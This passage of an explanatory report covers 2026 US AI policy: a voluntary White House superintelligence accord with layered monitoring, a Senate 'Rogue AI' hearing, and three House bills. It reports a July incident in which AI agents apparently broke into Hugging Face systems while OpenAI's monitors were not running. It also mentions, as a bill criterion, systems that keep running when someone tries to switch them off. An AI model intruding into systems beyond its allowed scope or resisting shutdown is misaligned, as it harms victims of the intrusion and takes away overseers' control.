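Cruz's change is the most striking, because his committee controls the main Senate bills. He said on the television programme *The View* that Musk had put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10% to 20%, and he called Coxon's warning "highly disturbing" (TMZ, *Ted Cruz Says Elon Musk Told Him A.I. Has 10% to 20%*, 2026). But Musk had given him that figure in January, on Cruz's own podcast, and in August Cruz cancelled a committee session on AI legislation. His shift by September was probably due more to the public mood and the intrusion than to anything he had learned about the odds. While calling Coxon's warning disturbing, he was also sharing posts that cast doubt on Coxon's motives. The bill that senators were negotiating would still have overridden some state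 laws, the goal he had failed to reach in 2025. But he now accepted that there was a danger to legislate about, which he had left out of his case in 2025.

Altman's position changed less than the quotations suggest. He had called it disastrous to let officials refuse a company permission to release a model, which is different from having outside evaluators watch the company. Amodei changed his position only on timing, and he explained the change.

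### The accord and the "Rogue AI" hearing

On 29 September six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. They were Amodei, Musk, Huang, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. Microsoft's chief executive attended but did not sign. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the accord's four layers of oversight. Companies are to monitor their models' abilities and behaviour, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and make a board committee responsible for all of it.

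Among other things, the controls should stop models from hacking into systems in unintended ways and should cover biological and chemical threats. Trump had therefore endorsed precautions against several of the "things bad" he had called a hoax two weeks before. The same day, he still blamed fears about AI on a Democratic hoax, according to *Trump Says Bill Gates Loves AI* (Leeman, 2026).

The accord is voluntary, and Trump called it "morally binding". When asked why the rules were not tougher, he said that the chief executives "love" America, according to The Free Press Journal's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. The accord could still do some good. In July OpenAI did not run its monitors on the tests in question, and an auditor who asked which tests the monitors covered might have found the gap. But the auditor would have reported to a committee of OpenAI's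 own board, and there would have been no penalty if the board did nothing. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes the accord as saying that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

The next day Hawley chaired a hearing of a Senate homeland security subcommittee called "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". Richard Blumenthal dismissed the accord, saying companies could simply stop being "morally bound". Chris Painter, METR's president, told the senators that agents can now do work that takes human experts days. He said they act too fast and too often for people to supervise in detail, so companies use AI systems to watch other AI systems. He wanted companies and the government to publish more about what models can do, how well safeguards work and what goes wrong.

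Krishnan (2026) reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* that Hawley argued for strict liability, saying that "if you make a faulty product and it causes people harm", you have to pay. He had made a similar case to Altman in May 2023, when there was no known case of an AI agent attacking anyone. The July intrusion suits his argument better than a pandemic would, since Hugging Face is an identifiable victim and OpenAI can afford to pay. The word "product" fits badly, though, because OpenAI had not sold the model to anyone. A bill from Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, the AI Agent Accountability Act, would avoid this problem by letting hacking victims sue both the developer and the operator of an agent. The hearing ended without agreement on what to do next.

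### Three bills and a stalled negotiation

Amy Klobuchar and Cruz had hoped to agree on a bill about nuclear and biological threats that AI makes possible, but by 29 September their talks had stalled. Cruz told Everett and Gold that the two parties had not agreed on the text, that any committee vote would have to wait until after the election, and that he was "frustrated by that". Earlier in the month the Senate's second-ranking Republican, John Barrasso, had cited the short calendar and other priorities. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was weak. None of them cited disbelief in the danger as an obstacle, although the president's use of the word "hoax" gave Republicans little reason to hurry.

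In the House, three bills stood for three different answers.

- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would require safety plans, incident reports and independent audits. According to Crowell & Moring, it would also let the commerce secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk".
- **The AI Kill Switch Act**, from the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would make developers keep the technical means to shut their systems down, and would let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents.
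- **The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act**, from Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced development until a federal agency exists to protect the public.

The July intrusion is a useful test of all three proposals. A kill switch would have made little difference, because OpenAI could stop its own tests and did so once it understood what was happening. But it lacked an alarm that somebody acted on. The FRONTIER Act's audits and incident reports come closer to addressing that problem, and its emergency power covers models that a company uses only internally. However, the secretary would have to know of a danger before it became a disaster, and on 12 July even OpenAI did not know. Sanders and Casar's definition of superintelligence includes the ability to get into secured systems without authorisation, which the July agents had.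 It also has other criteria, such as continuing to run when a person tries to switch the system off. If a model had to meet only one or two of them, the ban might cover systems that already exist.

### The elections and the state of the bills in December

On 3 November Democrats won majorities in both houses, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. In one exit poll 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Many of them may have been thinking about electricity bills, since the question combined AI with data centres and voters also passed more than 40 local measures to restrict data centres. In a September poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% of Americans said AI was developing "too fast", but they could have said so because they feared extinction or because they feared losing their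 jobs.

Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, won a House seat in California. His federal programme revives parts of both, including independently verified safety standards, fines for breaking them and protection for whistleblowers. He will be one new member among hundreds, but more members of Congress now have a view on AI safety. A new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House had more than two dozen members by the end of November, and Moran is one of its three chairs. Members want it to examine why AI systems fail and share the findings with Congress.

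Even with every seat filled and every Democrat in favour, a bill would need four Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate. Overriding a veto would take eleven Republican votes in the Senate and up to 31 in the House. Trump had repeatedly said little regulation was needed, according to an Associated Press report published by WFTV in November. Cruz, who will lose his chairmanship, told the agency he hoped the parties could find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk". He opposed a proposal by the Democratic senator John Hickenlooper to move the subject into a new select committee, and some incoming House chairs were lobbying against a similar idea. If neither chamber creates one, the bills will return to the committees that failed to advance them in 2026.

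At the end of November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed a federal law requiring risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on the speed of recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. The first two resemble measures Congress was already considering. The speed limits go well beyond Trahan's revised bill, which would add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement. Amodei still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". That week, a new group called Irreplaceable began a pause campaign modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s.

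By 4 December, WPXI reported, there was no clear consensus on which ideas could reach a final bill, or on whether federal rules should override state ones. The AI measure closest to passing was a set of limits on chip exports, which members hoped to attach to the annual defence bill. Unless Congress passes them in the last weeks of the session, the FRONTIER Act, the AI Kill Switch Act and the ban on superintelligence will lapse in early January, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.
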